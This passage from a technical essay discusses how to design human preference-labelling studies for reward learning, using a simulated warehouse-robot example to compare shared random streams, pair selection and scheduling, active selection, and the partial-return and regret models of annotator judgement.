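| Taxes as a share of output | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

Matching by seed turns an inconclusive result on wealth inequality into a clear one. The estimated effects are the same in both columns of intervals, so the added precision comes entirely from how the analysis treats the variation between seeds. Sharma describes the gains for output and taxes as an order of magnitude, but the interval shrinks tenfold for output and just under threefold for taxes.

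Correlations as high as 0.99 are unlikely in the warehouse. Sharma's seeds were used in training as well as evaluation, and each seed seems to have led training to one of a few tax regimes, with or without the basic income. Policies A to D have already finished training, so their episodes share only 60 seconds of events.

Sakib tested whether shared randomness also helps an agent learn. A small language model practised back-office tasks in a simulator, such as cancelling orders and issuing refunds. It tried each task eight times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average. The eight attempts either shared one schedule of tool faults or each had their own. In the shared schedule, random draws were keyed to the tool, the record it acted on and the number of repeats. At the start of training, the luck share was 0.33 to 0.38. Sakib had measured only 0.03 in an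 early version of the simulator, which tied faults to the order of calls. That may partly explain the lower figure, but Sakib fixed several other defects at the same time.

Before most of the runs, Sakib set a primary criterion for each of two kinds of noise. Shared schedules had to raise the average success rate over the course of training by at least 0.03 and help in all three repetitions. The results met neither criterion. With tool faults, the average gain was 0.037, but one repetition showed a loss of 0.002. When the grader instead recorded 10% of successes as failures, the gain was 0.003, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.033. The final success rate under tool faults was higher with shared schedules (66.8%) than without (61.8%), but three repetitions are too few to settle the question.

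Less noisy comparisons do not always mean faster learning, as a small counterexample shows. An agent makes eight attempts, each time choosing between two actions, one of which always succeeds. The grader misses 10% of successes. When all eight attempts share the grader's error, the variance of the difference between two scores falls from 0.495 to 0.450, but the variance of the gradient, which determines how the policy changes, rises from 0.002615 to 0.005845. It rises because a shared error removes the whole group's update, while separate errors affect only individual attempts. In measurements on eight saved versions of the language model, shared schedules reduced gradient variance by 21 to 30% for grading errors and 40 to 63% for tool faults. The counterexample is therefore not typical of that model, but it shows that sharing random events does not always reduce gradient variance.

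Both studies support sharing streams when the aim is to find out which policy performs better, but neither tests human labels. Sharma measured economic outcomes, and a program scored the attempts in Sakib's study. There are reasons to doubt that sharing streams always helps people teach a reward model.

### What identical events hide

Some warehouse streams begin with a fallen box in an aisle, and none of the four policies ever moves it. Let $x(e)$ be the number of orders completed in an episode and let $z(e)$ be 1 if the box is there and 0 otherwise. If the score is $\hat R(e) = w\,x(e) + v\,z(e)$, the Bradley-Terry log-odds of preferring episode 1 are

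$$w\,[x(e_1) - x(e_2)] + v\,[z(e_1) - z(e_2)]$$

Within a stream, either both episodes have the box or neither does, so the second term is always 0 and every value of $v$ fits the labels equally well. More within-stream labels won't help determine $v$, and the reward model may learn an arbitrary value for a clear aisle.

*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about side-by-side judgements of answers to the same prompt. These judgements identify only how the answers' scores differ, so scores can't be compared across prompts. Ratings of single answers don't have this limitation.

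The missing value often does no harm. If no policy can affect the box, its value adds the same amount to every policy's score on a given stream and can't change which policy is best. The missing value matters if a later policy learns to push boxes aside, since the reward model hasn't learned whether that is worth the time. It also matters if the developers want to pick the best episodes from different streams or flag every episode below a fixed score.

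Another drawback of sharing random events is that it can produce more ties. In Sakib's study, 52 to 54% of the groups had identical scores on all eight attempts when the tool faults were shared, compared with about 13% when they weren't. A warehouse stream with three easy orders could similarly leave annotators with two almost equal episodes. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, warns that comparing similar outputs from one prompt forces annotators to break ties subjectively. It adds that a "tie" button doesn't fully solve this, because people find it hard to agree on how close counts as a tie.

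Sharing also reduces the variety of events in the data. The warehouse's 160 episodes cover 40 streams, but they could have covered 160. If one stream in 20 contains a blocked loading bay, the chance that the study never includes one is 13% with 40 streams and about 0.03% with 160. Sakib checked for this kind of drawback by testing the trained agents on two types of fault absent from training. The agents trained with shared schedules did 2.3 percentage points better, though the 90% interval ran from −0.4 to 5.2. Where simulation takes little compute, developers can get more variety without giving up shared streams. For example, they could run two policies on each of 240 streams and still show annotators 240 pairs.

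Another argument against sharing random events is that luck isn't necessarily noise to a reward model. Suppose C drops an item through bad luck and the annotator prefers A's episode. The label is misleading evidence about the two policies, but it may be sound evidence about behaviour, because people do prefer robots that don't drop things. If the log records the drop, the reward model can learn to score dropping lower without penalising the rest of C's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues relied on something similar when they compared clips with different starting states. The argument fails if the log omits the drop, because the reward model then has to attribute the preference to some other difference between the episodes.

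### Evidence from comparisons across prompts

The closest test comes from research on language models. A prompt plays a similar role to a stream, because two answers to one prompt face the same task. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, compared reward models trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt with reward models trained on pairs of answers to different prompts. They used six language models, two datasets and 40,000 labels in the main comparison. An existing reward model labeled the pairs, with errors more likely when the two scores were closer. They tested each new reward model by having it choose the best of 500 answers to a prompt. Training on comparisons across prompts gave better results, even though the test only required choices within a prompt.

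They explain the result by saying that answers to different prompts tend to have scores that are further apart, so annotators make fewer mistakes. To check this, they scored ten answers per prompt and built pairs from either the two middle answers or the best and the worst. With the middle answers, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparing across prompts helped a great deal. The advantage mostly disappeared with the best and worst answers, though comparing across prompts did no obvious harm. Randomly chosen pairs were about as similar as the middle ones, so the results for middle answers are probably closer to ordinary practice.

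*Reviving The Classics* (2025) later found similar evidence when it compared several methods of choosing which pairs to label, using three language models. In most cases, comparing across prompts helped the reward model learn faster, with a noticeable improvement for a method that picks the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain.

So variation between streams can make individual pairs easier to judge, even though it makes policies harder to rank. To see both effects in the warehouse numbers, suppose A completes one more order than C on average, outcomes follow a normal distribution, and each order adds one point to the Bradley-Terry score.

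| | Shared stream | Separate streams |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference in orders | 2 | 8 |
| Annotator prefers the episode with more orders | 76% | 84% |
| Annotator prefers the better policy's episode | 68% | 62% |

When the two episodes use separate random streams, annotators identify the better episode more often, which helps a reward model that scores episodes. But the better episode comes from the better policy less often, which hurts a ranking of policies.

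The advantage for reward learning may be smaller with human annotators. The simulated annotator in the study by Sun and colleagues scored every answer on one common scale, so comparing a recipe with a legal summary was no harder than comparing two recipes with the same gap in score. People may find it harder, and they may disagree about how to allow for the difference in task. In the warehouse, one annotator might prefer a robot that completed 9 of 12 orders, while another prefers one that completed all 7 of its own. Asking "Which robot handled its orders better?" encourages annotators to allow for luck, and they may do so by different amounts.

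### When to add pairs from different streams

The warehouse study has good reason to keep its 240 within-stream pairs as the core, because its developers want to know which policy is better, its luck share is high, and its question is about the robot rather than its circumstances. Pairs from different streams are worth adding if the reward model will score episodes from different streams on one scale, if a later policy could change something that is always the same within a pair, or if annotators call many within-stream pairs ties. The decision to add them is easier when the luck share is low, because separate streams then add little noise to the ranking.

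Adding such pairs requires no new episodes. In *FlowCred*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran four candidate prompts for a video generator on the same four seeds. The resulting grid let them compare different prompts on the same seed and different seeds for the same prompt, although they used automatic scorers instead of people. The warehouse episodes form a similar grid of policies and streams. Of the 12,720 possible pairs, 12,480 join episodes from different streams, and 3,120 of those show the same policy twice. Same-policy pairs are a useful test because any strong preference must come from the stream or from the policy's own randomness. If annotators nearly always choose the episode with fewer orders to handle, they are probably not allowing for luck.

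None of these studies says how many pairs should combine episodes from different streams. A reasonable start would be 24, a tenth of the number of within-stream pairs, which would add 30 minutes of annotators' time. The developers would then need to log two seeds per judgement, and they should rank policies using only the within-stream pairs. Before training on the extra labels, they can check how well a reward model fitted to the within-stream pairs predicts those labels. With 24 labels, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the check will reveal only a large failure. If it reveals one, the developers need more pairs that combine streams.

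## Which policies to pair, and how often

Each of the six policy pairings gets 40 of the 240 within-stream pairs. The developers could instead collect more judgements on policies that are hard to tell apart, or use a program to select the pairs predicted to be most informative. They must first choose the four policies, though, and changing how the pairs are allocated can't fill the gaps left by a poor choice.

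### Policies that fail in different ways

Suppose the four warehouse policies differ in both their skill and their faults. A is fast but passes close to the shelves. B drives well but drops items. C is slower than A but keeps its distance from the shelves. D comes from early in training and often stops for no reason. The recordings then include both fast, careless episodes and slower, careful ones.

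To see why this variety matters, suppose a reward model scores an episode as $wx - uh$, where $x$ is the number of orders completed and $h$ the number of near-collisions. If the developers had recorded only one strong and one weak policy, and the strong one always completed 6 more orders with 3 fewer near-collisions, the score difference would always be $6w + 3u$. A model with $w = 0.5$ and $u = 0$ and a model with $w = 0$ and $u = 1$ both give a difference of 3. Both therefore predict that annotators choose the strong policy 95% of the time, and they fit the labels equally well.

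When A completes 2 more orders than C but has 2 more near-collisions, the first model predicts that annotators will choose A 73% of the time, and the second predicts 12%. A few labels comparing A with C can show which model is right, whereas no number of labels comparing strong policies with weak ones can.

Episodes recorded from a single checkpoint on the same stream differ only through the policy's own random choices. If the robot always passes the shelves at the same distance, $h$ drops out of every comparison, as the fallen box did.

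Average success rates are a poor guide to choosing varied policies. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, trained five robot policies on the same 100 demonstrations of each task and ran each policy 25 times per task. One policy opened a drawer every time but never put a marker in its holder, while another never opened the drawer but placed the marker in 88% of trials. When the task was to close a laptop, one policy began lowering the lid in all 25 trials but got it halfway down only once. Another nearly closed it in 24 trials and fully closed it in 7.

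The warehouse developers can look for such differences without annotators by running a dozen candidate policies, logging orders, near-collisions, drops and stops, and picking four policies for which these measures don't all rise and fall together. They should also avoid policies that fail at everything, because two robots that both make no progress give an annotator little to compare. On the tasks that evaluators rated hardest, the systems tested by Nguyen and colleagues succeeded only 0.4% of the time.

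### How much one label can teach

*Reviving The Classics* gives a formula for the information in a set of comparisons. Let $\phi$ be the list of features that the reward model weighs, such as orders and near-collisions, and let $p_i$ be the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first episode of pair $i$. The information about the weights is

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(\phi_{i,1}-\phi_{i,2})(\phi_{i,1}-\phi_{i,2})^\top$$

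The factor $p(1-p)$ measures how unpredictable the answer is. It is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.09 at $p = 0.9$, so 36 labels on pairs with $p = 0.5$ carry as much information as 100 labels on pairs with $p = 0.9$ if the feature differences are the same.

They are rarely the same. Two nearly identical episodes also have $p = 0.5$, which gives the largest possible factor, but their feature difference is close to 0. The product is therefore also close to 0, and the annotator's answer barely affects any weight. The table shows both effects when orders are the only feature and each order adds one point to the score.

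| Difference in orders | Annotator prefers the better episode | $p(1-p)$ | Information about the value of an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 0.17 |

With one feature, a comparison is most informative when the episodes differ by about 2.4 orders, where the annotator's answer is 92% predictable. With several features, two episodes can have large differences that offset each other in the annotator's judgment. For example, the choice between a fast, risky episode and a slow, careful one is hard to predict, and it shows how annotators trade speed against safety. Policies that fail in different ways produce many such pairs.

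### Building the balanced schedule

The developers number the streams 1 to 40, the annotators 1 to 6, and the pairings 1 to 6 in the order A–B, B–C, C–D, A–C, B–D, A–D. To choose the annotator for each pair, they add the stream number to the pairing number, divide by 6, and add 1 to the remainder. For the A–C pair on stream 17, 17 + 4 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 3, so the pair goes to annotator 4.

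This rule sends the six pairs from any stream to six different people, so nobody sees the same orders twice among the 240 first labels. Each annotator gives 40 of these labels, with 6 or 7 from every pairing. The 120 second labels bring each annotator to exactly 10 judgements per pairing. A later section discusses who should give the second labels.

| | Distinct pairs | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
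| Each of 6 pairings | 40 | 60 |
| Each of 4 policies | 120 | 180 |
| Each of 6 annotators | up to 60 | 60, with 10 per pairing |
| Whole study | 240 | 360 |

The order of the judgements matters too. Each annotator's 60 judgements divide into ten blocks of six. Each block takes seven and a half minutes and includes every pairing once, in shuffled order, so anything that changes during the session, such as the annotator's attention, affects all six pairings about equally. If someone leaves after six blocks, their 36 judgements are still balanced across the pairings.

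### What an uneven schedule confounds

Giving each annotator one pairing would be simpler, since there are six of each, but it can make one annotator's taste look like a general preference. Suppose annotators 1 to 3 like speed and choose A over C 70% of the time, while annotators 4 to 6 choose A only 30% of the time. If annotator 1 judges all 60 A–C pairs, A wins about 42, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so A looks clearly better. Under the balanced schedule, A wins about 30 of 60, and the developers can also see that the annotators disagree.

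Time of day can distort the results in the same way. Suppose annotators would prefer A to B and C to D equally often, in 80% of pairs, but they judge all the C–D pairs in the evening, when they guess 30% of the time. C's share then falls to $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.15$, or 71%. C still ranks above D, but the gap in their Bradley-Terry scores shrinks by about a third. A reader would conclude that A's advantage over B is larger than C's over D, although the two are equal.

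This problem is larger for projects that test physical robots in many places. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split their test sites into two random halves and ranked the systems separately in each. The two rankings put about 85% of the pairs of systems in the same order on two kinds of robot, but only 59% on a low-cost arm, where chance would give 50%. Ranking that arm's policies at half the sites would therefore have been little help in predicting their order at the other half.

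*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) prevents evaluators from saving easy tasks for a policy they like. A central server draws two policies at random and hides their identities before the evaluator chooses a scene and a task. Random assignment balances a schedule only on average, though. With 612 comparisons, the remaining imbalances are probably small, but with 60 judgements per annotator it is safer to fix the schedule's counts in advance.

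### Why the comparisons must connect

Comparisons between policies form a graph in which each policy is a point and a line joins any two policies that annotators have compared. If annotators compare only A with B and C with D, the graph has two separate parts. Adding 10 points to the scores of both A and B doesn't change the predicted preference within either pair, so the labels can't be used to tell whether A is better than C or to rank all four policies.

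Three pairings are enough to connect four policies, but the choice of pairings affects the precision. The table compares four ways of dividing 240 labels among pairings and gives the standard error of the estimated difference between two policies' scores. The standard errors are calculated for policies that are about equally good, so a pairing with $n$ labels measures the log-odds with a variance of $1/(0.25n)$.

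| Pairings judged | Labels for each | A and B | B and D | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, C–D | 120 | 0.18 | No estimate | No estimate |
| A–B, B–C, C–D | 80 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| A–B, A–C, A–D | 80 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| All six | 40 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Judging all six pairings is never worse than a chain or a common baseline here, because each comparison also gives indirect evidence about other pairs. For example, labels on A–C and C–B help estimate the preference between A and B. Unlike a chain, the full schedule can also reveal cycles, in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

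Even in a connected schedule, if policy D loses all 120 of its pairs, its score stays finite only if the fit is regularized. D should show what failure looks like but still win some of its pairs.

These rules apply to a table with one score per policy. A reward model scores behaviour, so it can compare policies that were never paired. If it learns from A–B pairs that dropping an item is bad, it can apply that to an episode of C. Whether it does so correctly depends on the features it has learned, so it is worth testing with direct comparisons between C and A or B.

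### Ranking policies and learning a reward

The largest recent collections of human comparisons of robots were made to rank policies. In RoboArena, evaluators at seven universities made 612 blind comparisons among seven policies. For each one, they ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, then gave a preference, a progress score from 0 to 100 and a written explanation. To check the ranking, Atreya and colleagues also ran all seven policies on every task, for 4,284 episodes in total. The comparisons produced a ranking closer to the one from this full set than a conventional evaluation on fixed tasks did.

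Some pairs are more informative than others, even when both episodes in each pair use the same scene. Two policies may both succeed at an easy task and both fail at a hard one. Atreya and colleagues therefore added hidden task groups to the Bradley-Terry model, each with its own difficulty and its own adjustment for each policy. The fitting procedure infers the groups from the preferences alone.

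*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the warehouse study because its robots are simulated. The researchers rebuilt scenes from robot videos as simulations, ran six policies from the same starting conditions, and collected more than 8,500 preference pairs from crowd workers. The workers also had to explain each choice in writing, which the researchers found made the answers more accurate.

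The ranking leaves out ties, which can exaggerate a small difference between policies. Suppose that, of 40 A–C pairs, annotators call 30 ties, choose A in 8 and choose C in 2. Without the ties, A wins 80% of the pairs. If each tie counts as half a win, A wins 57.5%. A ranks above C either way, so the treatment of ties may matter little for a ranking, but a reward model fitted to the 80% figure would learn far too large a gap.

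RoboColosseum covers eight systems and 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. After an initial round, Nguyen and colleagues used active selection to decide which two systems should meet. For a pairing $a$ with $n_a$ comparisons so far and an estimated variance of $\hat\Sigma_a$, the probability of choosing it next is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a+1}}$$

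One rule chooses each pairing with probability proportional to how much one more comparison is expected to reduce its standard error. If two pairings have equal variance, one with 10 comparisons is about 7.6 times as likely to be chosen next as one with 40. With this rule, the ranking agreed with the full-data ranking on about 90% of pairs of systems after 400 to 500 comparisons, whereas uniform sampling needed about 1,000.

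That saving may not carry over to the warehouse. The eight systems in the test form 28 pairings, so 1,000 comparisons is about 36 per pairing, and the advantage shrank as data accumulated. The warehouse already has 40 comparisons per pairing. The ranking in the test was also based on whether each system completed its task, not on the evaluators' preferences.

A ranking of seven policies needs only seven scores, or a few dozen numbers if it allows for task difficulty, whereas a small reward network can have thousands of weights. Once D is known to be the worst policy, further comparisons with it add little to the ranking. A reward model may still need them, because D's recordings show behaviour that the other policies avoid but that a new policy could produce during training. RoboArena's server saves each policy's observations and actions, so its comparisons could also be used to train a reward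 model, but a good ranking is no evidence that the reward model would be good.

### What tests of active selection found

For reward learning, active selection has to choose particular recordings, and the simplest rule takes the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50%. This rule has trouble with the identical episodes described above. A better rule uses several plausible reward models. If $p_k$ is the prediction of model $k$ and $H$ is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, the expected information gain from a label is

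$$H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)$$

Suppose half the models predict that A's episode has a 95% chance of being preferred, and the other half predict 5%. The average is 50%, and the expected information gain from a label is 0.71 bits, because the label will show which half is probably right. If every model predicts 50%, the gain is 0.

The clearest successes come from text. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) sampled eight answers to each instruction and selected one pair for labelling. Choosing the pair with the smallest predicted difference produced a better language model than choosing at random, which in turn beat choosing the pair with the largest. In another test, they chose among pairs from different instructions, and adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences to the other 15,000 made the trained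 model worse.

*Reviving The Classics* compared eight selection rules, and the best two maximised the determinant of the information matrix $\mathcal{I}$, which is larger when answers are less predictable and feature differences are more varied. A dataset with only one strong and one weak policy, like the one above, has a determinant of 0. These rules worked better when the researchers retrained the reward model after every small batch of labels, so they suit a study that alternates between labelling and retraining better than one that collects all its labels at once. In both text studies, reward models supplied the labels.

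The results for robots are more mixed. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses 12 simulated control tasks and synthetic labels, of which roughly 5 to 15% were wrong. Each reward model started with 8 labels and then received 60 more, chosen either at random or by information gain (active selection). The paper repeats this comparison for five ways of representing the reward model's uncertainty. The table shows how much active selection improved predictions on held-out pairs, averaged over the course of learning on a normalised scale.

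| How the reward model represents uncertainty | Gain over random pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Approximation around one trained network (Laplace) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Kalman filter, the method the paper proposes | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Randomly switching off parts of one network (dropout) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

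Active selection helped three methods, but the choice of method mattered more. With active selection, the Kalman filter scored 0.05 higher than the five networks. It gained only 0.01 from active selection, so it would still have been about 0.04 ahead with random pairs. When Zhou and Biyik used simpler selection rules, neither of the two best methods benefited from active selection. Despite the methods' different scores, policies trained on the actively learned rewards all performed about equally well.

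Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suggest when careful selection is worthwhile. Their simulated trainers judged single actions as right or wrong instead of comparing pairs, and the agent also received an ordinary reward. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, asking about the most uncertain actions kept a virtual adult's blood glucose in range 88.6% of the time, compared with 80.4% for random questions. In a taxi game, the two methods were almost equal. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, the advantage was largest on the map with the tightest constraints. They suggest that where many routes lead to success, an agent may be uncertain only because several actions are equally good, in which case asking about them is wasteful.

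None of these studies shows that active selection beats random pairs when people supply the labels. Zhou and Biyik tried labels from crowd workers, but no method predicted them well, which they attribute to differences between the workers' preferences. The earlier work on Atari with human labels went back to random pairs. There is good reason to expect a smaller gain with people than with synthetic annotators. Zhou and Biyik's synthetic annotators err exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, but a person who finds two episodes hard to compare may fall back on a habit, such as choosing the faster robot, and active selection would collect more of those answers.

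### A balanced core with a few marked extras

A small study should put most of its effort into a balanced core with randomly drawn streams, and add actively chosen pairs only as a supplement, marked as such. Researchers can use the core to rank the policies and measure how often annotators agree on ordinary pairs, and it remains useful if the developers later replace the reward model. Actively chosen pairs are less reusable because they reflect what one early model was uncertain about. They are also unusually hard, so agreement on them would understate agreement in general.

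The warehouse core already includes every within-stream pair, so active selection needs new recordings. The developers could run the four policies on 40 more streams, which takes 160 minutes of simulated time and gives 240 candidate pairs. They could then fit several reward models to the core, drop near-duplicate candidates, and choose the 24 with the highest information gain. Each annotator would judge four of these, for a total of 30 minutes of work across all annotators. Adding both these pairs and the 24 pairs from different streams suggested earlier would lengthen the study from 7.5 hours to 8.5.

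The log should mark each added pair as "active" and record the selection rule and reward model version. If the program samples pairs at random, as in RoboColosseum, the log should also record the probability of each draw so that analysts can reweight the data. The ranking of the four policies should use only the core pairs.

The larger potential waste is in the core pairs. If active selection could halve the number of pairs needed, as it did for RoboColosseum's ranking, 120 of the 240 core pairs would be unnecessary, and annotators would spend 2.5 hours on them. That is reasonable in a study of this size, given the lack of evidence with human labels. In a project that plans tens of thousands of judgements, the same proportional saving would justify a proper trial, with equal numbers of active and random pairs. The 24 extra pairs are far too few for such a trial. Zhou and Biyik averaged 144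 runs per method, and one of their five comparisons was still unclear.

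## What annotators watch and what they are asked

The six annotators judge the 240 pairs set by the schedule. What they see during each 75-second judgement and which question they answer both affect the reward model, which learns correctly only if people judge recordings in roughly the way its formula assumes.

### Short segments or whole episodes

In the warehouse study, both 60-second videos play at once, and the annotator then has about 15 seconds to decide. Playing them one after the other would bring each judgement to 135 seconds and the total to 13.5 hours. The one- or two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used take only a few seconds to judge.

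Short clips also make it easier to work out which actions people liked. When a recording's score is the sum of its steps' rewards, a label changes the reward of every step by the same amount. If the simulator runs at ten steps a second, a preference for A's one-minute episode raises the reward of all 600 steps, including the 20 in which A nearly hit a shelf. Only other labels can correct this. With a two-second clip, the label affects only 20 steps.

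A clip can end before the consequences of an action appear. In a two-second clip, a robot that takes a corner too fast looks efficient, even if it drops its item five seconds later.

Knox and colleagues tested segments of 1 to 20 steps in 30 small grid worlds with simulated labels. When the simulated annotators judged by summed reward, longer segments led to better policies from the same number of labels. The effect was large if the annotators never made mistakes and moderate if they did. However, the researchers didn't account for viewing time, so the results don't show that longer segments lead to better policies from the same hours of human work.

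Unlike simulated annotators, people also overlook parts of what they watch. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 12 people who had compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans into bins, spending about 26 seconds on each pair. They found it hard to settle on criteria, missed details and struggled to stay focused. One participant thought at first that the robot must never knock a can over, then changed his priorities when he saw it pick up a fallen can.

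Whole episodes suit the warehouse because its developers want to rank policies and an order takes many seconds to complete. They can cut the saved recordings into clips later if the reward model needs more detailed labels.

### Partial return and regret

The Bradley-Terry model needs a score for each segment, and researchers disagree about which score best describes people's judgements. The usual choice is the partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment. For a segment $\sigma$ with $n$ steps, the score in the Bradley-Terry formula is then

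$$G(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

Knox and colleagues propose regret instead. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it acts as well as possible, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the same total if it must take action $a$ first. Then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

A best possible action adds 0 to the regret, and a mistake adds a positive amount. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, with $-\text{regret}(\sigma)$ in place of $G(\sigma)$. If nothing in the environment is random, the intermediate terms cancel:

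$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left[G(\sigma) + V^*(s_n)\right]$$

In words, regret is what the agent could have earned from the start, minus what it did earn and what it can still earn.

The paper illustrates the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the clip ends when the car is about to crash into the wall. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crash subtracts 5 points and a scrape subtracts 1.

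| | Car heading for the wall | Car escaping the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible total from the start | 0 | −1 |
| Reward during the clip (partial return) | 0 | −1 |
| Best possible total after the clip | −5 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 5) = 5 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that 73% of people will choose the car heading for the wall, because the clip ends before the crash. The regret model predicts that over 99% will choose the escape, which seems much closer to what people would do. If the first clip ran long enough to show the crash, its partial return would be −5, and both models would predict a preference for the escape.

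The two models make identical predictions when the environment has no randomness, both segments start in the same state, and both run to the end of the task. The starting values then cancel and the final values are 0, so only the partial returns differ.

The warehouse meets the second condition because both policies start from the same saved state. It meets the third only if annotators treat the end of the video as the end of the work. If the video stops just before a robot delivers an item, some annotators will give it credit for the delivery, so the instructions should tell them not to. The first condition fails because items can slip at random, and an unlucky drop counts against a robot under the partial-return model but not under the regret model. Shared streams reduce this difference by giving both robots the same luck on the same grip.

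Because outcomes depend partly on luck, even perfectly consistent judgements of them can hide whether a risk was worth taking. Knox and colleagues give the example of a safe action that scores 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to win or lose, where a loss scores −10. The gamble is worth taking if a win scores 11 but not if it scores 9. Annotators who judge only outcomes will give the same labels in both cases, ranking the win first, the safe action second and the loss last. Annotators who judge decisions would prefer the gamble in the first case, even after a loss, and the safe action in the second.

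### What people preferred in the delivery task

Knox and colleagues built a game to test which model describes people better. In the game, a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the episode. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts, practised driving, and then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. After screening, the dataset contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people over 1,245 distinct pairs.

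The researchers collected the data in two stages. In the first, they sorted nearly 30 million possible pairs by how far the two segments differed in partial return and in change of state value, then sampled many pairs on which the two models disagreed. In the second, they added pairs meant only to help the partial-return model, which had failed on the first-stage data. The paper reports 1,437 pairs from the first stage and 311 from the second, which leaves 64 of the 1,812 unexplained.

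Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. A coin toss would score 0.69. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 56% and 54% for the answers people actually gave, so neither model predicted individual choices well. Adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, didn't improve either model.

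According to a more flexible model, people gave the van's prospects at the end of a segment almost as much weight as the rewards within it, but gave its prospects at the start only about half as much. This means they only partly allowed for a difficult start. Pairs that begin in the same state don't require this allowance, which is another reason to use them.

With 18 to 91 human labels, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial return model, but with about 180 or more, both always did. On 100 other maps with the same rewards, the researchers found no significant difference. Regret requires an estimate of the best possible behaviour under each reward function that the optimiser tries. Knox and colleagues approximated this for a reward with six weights, but it would be much harder for a neural network reward in a larger simulator. For the warehouse, partial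 return on whole episodes is the more practical choice.

### Why some pairs need different end times

On the first-stage data, the partial-return model learned a reward whose policy scored −12.7, while the regret model's policy scored 0.999, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best possible scores 1. Removing only the pairs in which a segment ended early gave the same two results, so those pairs were essential.

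Pairs of segments with different lengths matter because pairs of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward. Suppose one segment ends at the destination on its first move and another on its third. If arriving earns 50 points and every other move loses 1, the first segment scores 50 and the second scores $-1-1+50$, or 48. If the learned reward is 2 points too high at every step, the totals become 52 and $1+1+52$, or 54. The late arrival now scores higher, so labels from people who prefer to arrive early rule out the error.

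This works only if the reward after the end is fixed at 0. Otherwise the constant would also apply to the empty steps after an early arrival and would cancel again. Knox and colleagues warn that people may not think of that time as worthless, for example if finishing early frees the agent for other work. Such pairs aren't needed for the warehouse, because its episodes have a fixed length, but a team whose episodes can end early does need them.

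### Influencing how people judge

A team can also change how people judge so that their answers fit the preference model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in the delivery game. In the first experiment, they showed people each segment's partial return, labelled "score", or its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". In the second, they trained people to follow one of the two preference models. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

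The table gives the percentage of preferences that matched each of two simple rules: always choose the higher partial return, and always choose the lower regret. In each cell, the first figure is for the control group and the second is for the group steered towards that rule.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the statistic | 39 to 43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
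| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Showing participants the statistic worked well but requires the true reward, which a real project doesn't have. Training is more practical. Participants worked through an example, then judged two sets of six practice pairs with feedback. They also answered a question written for their rule, such as which path had the highest score so far, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the question's wording.

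Regret training did not carry over to a new game, in which a spaceship replaced the van and the rewards changed. People trained on regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained on partial return, and rated themselves worse at working out the statistic. The researchers blame mental fatigue and note that the control group already followed regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

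Wording had a smaller effect, and not always the intended one. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to judge a segment by its outcome and the prospects it led to. The question instead produced a significant shift towards judging by regret.

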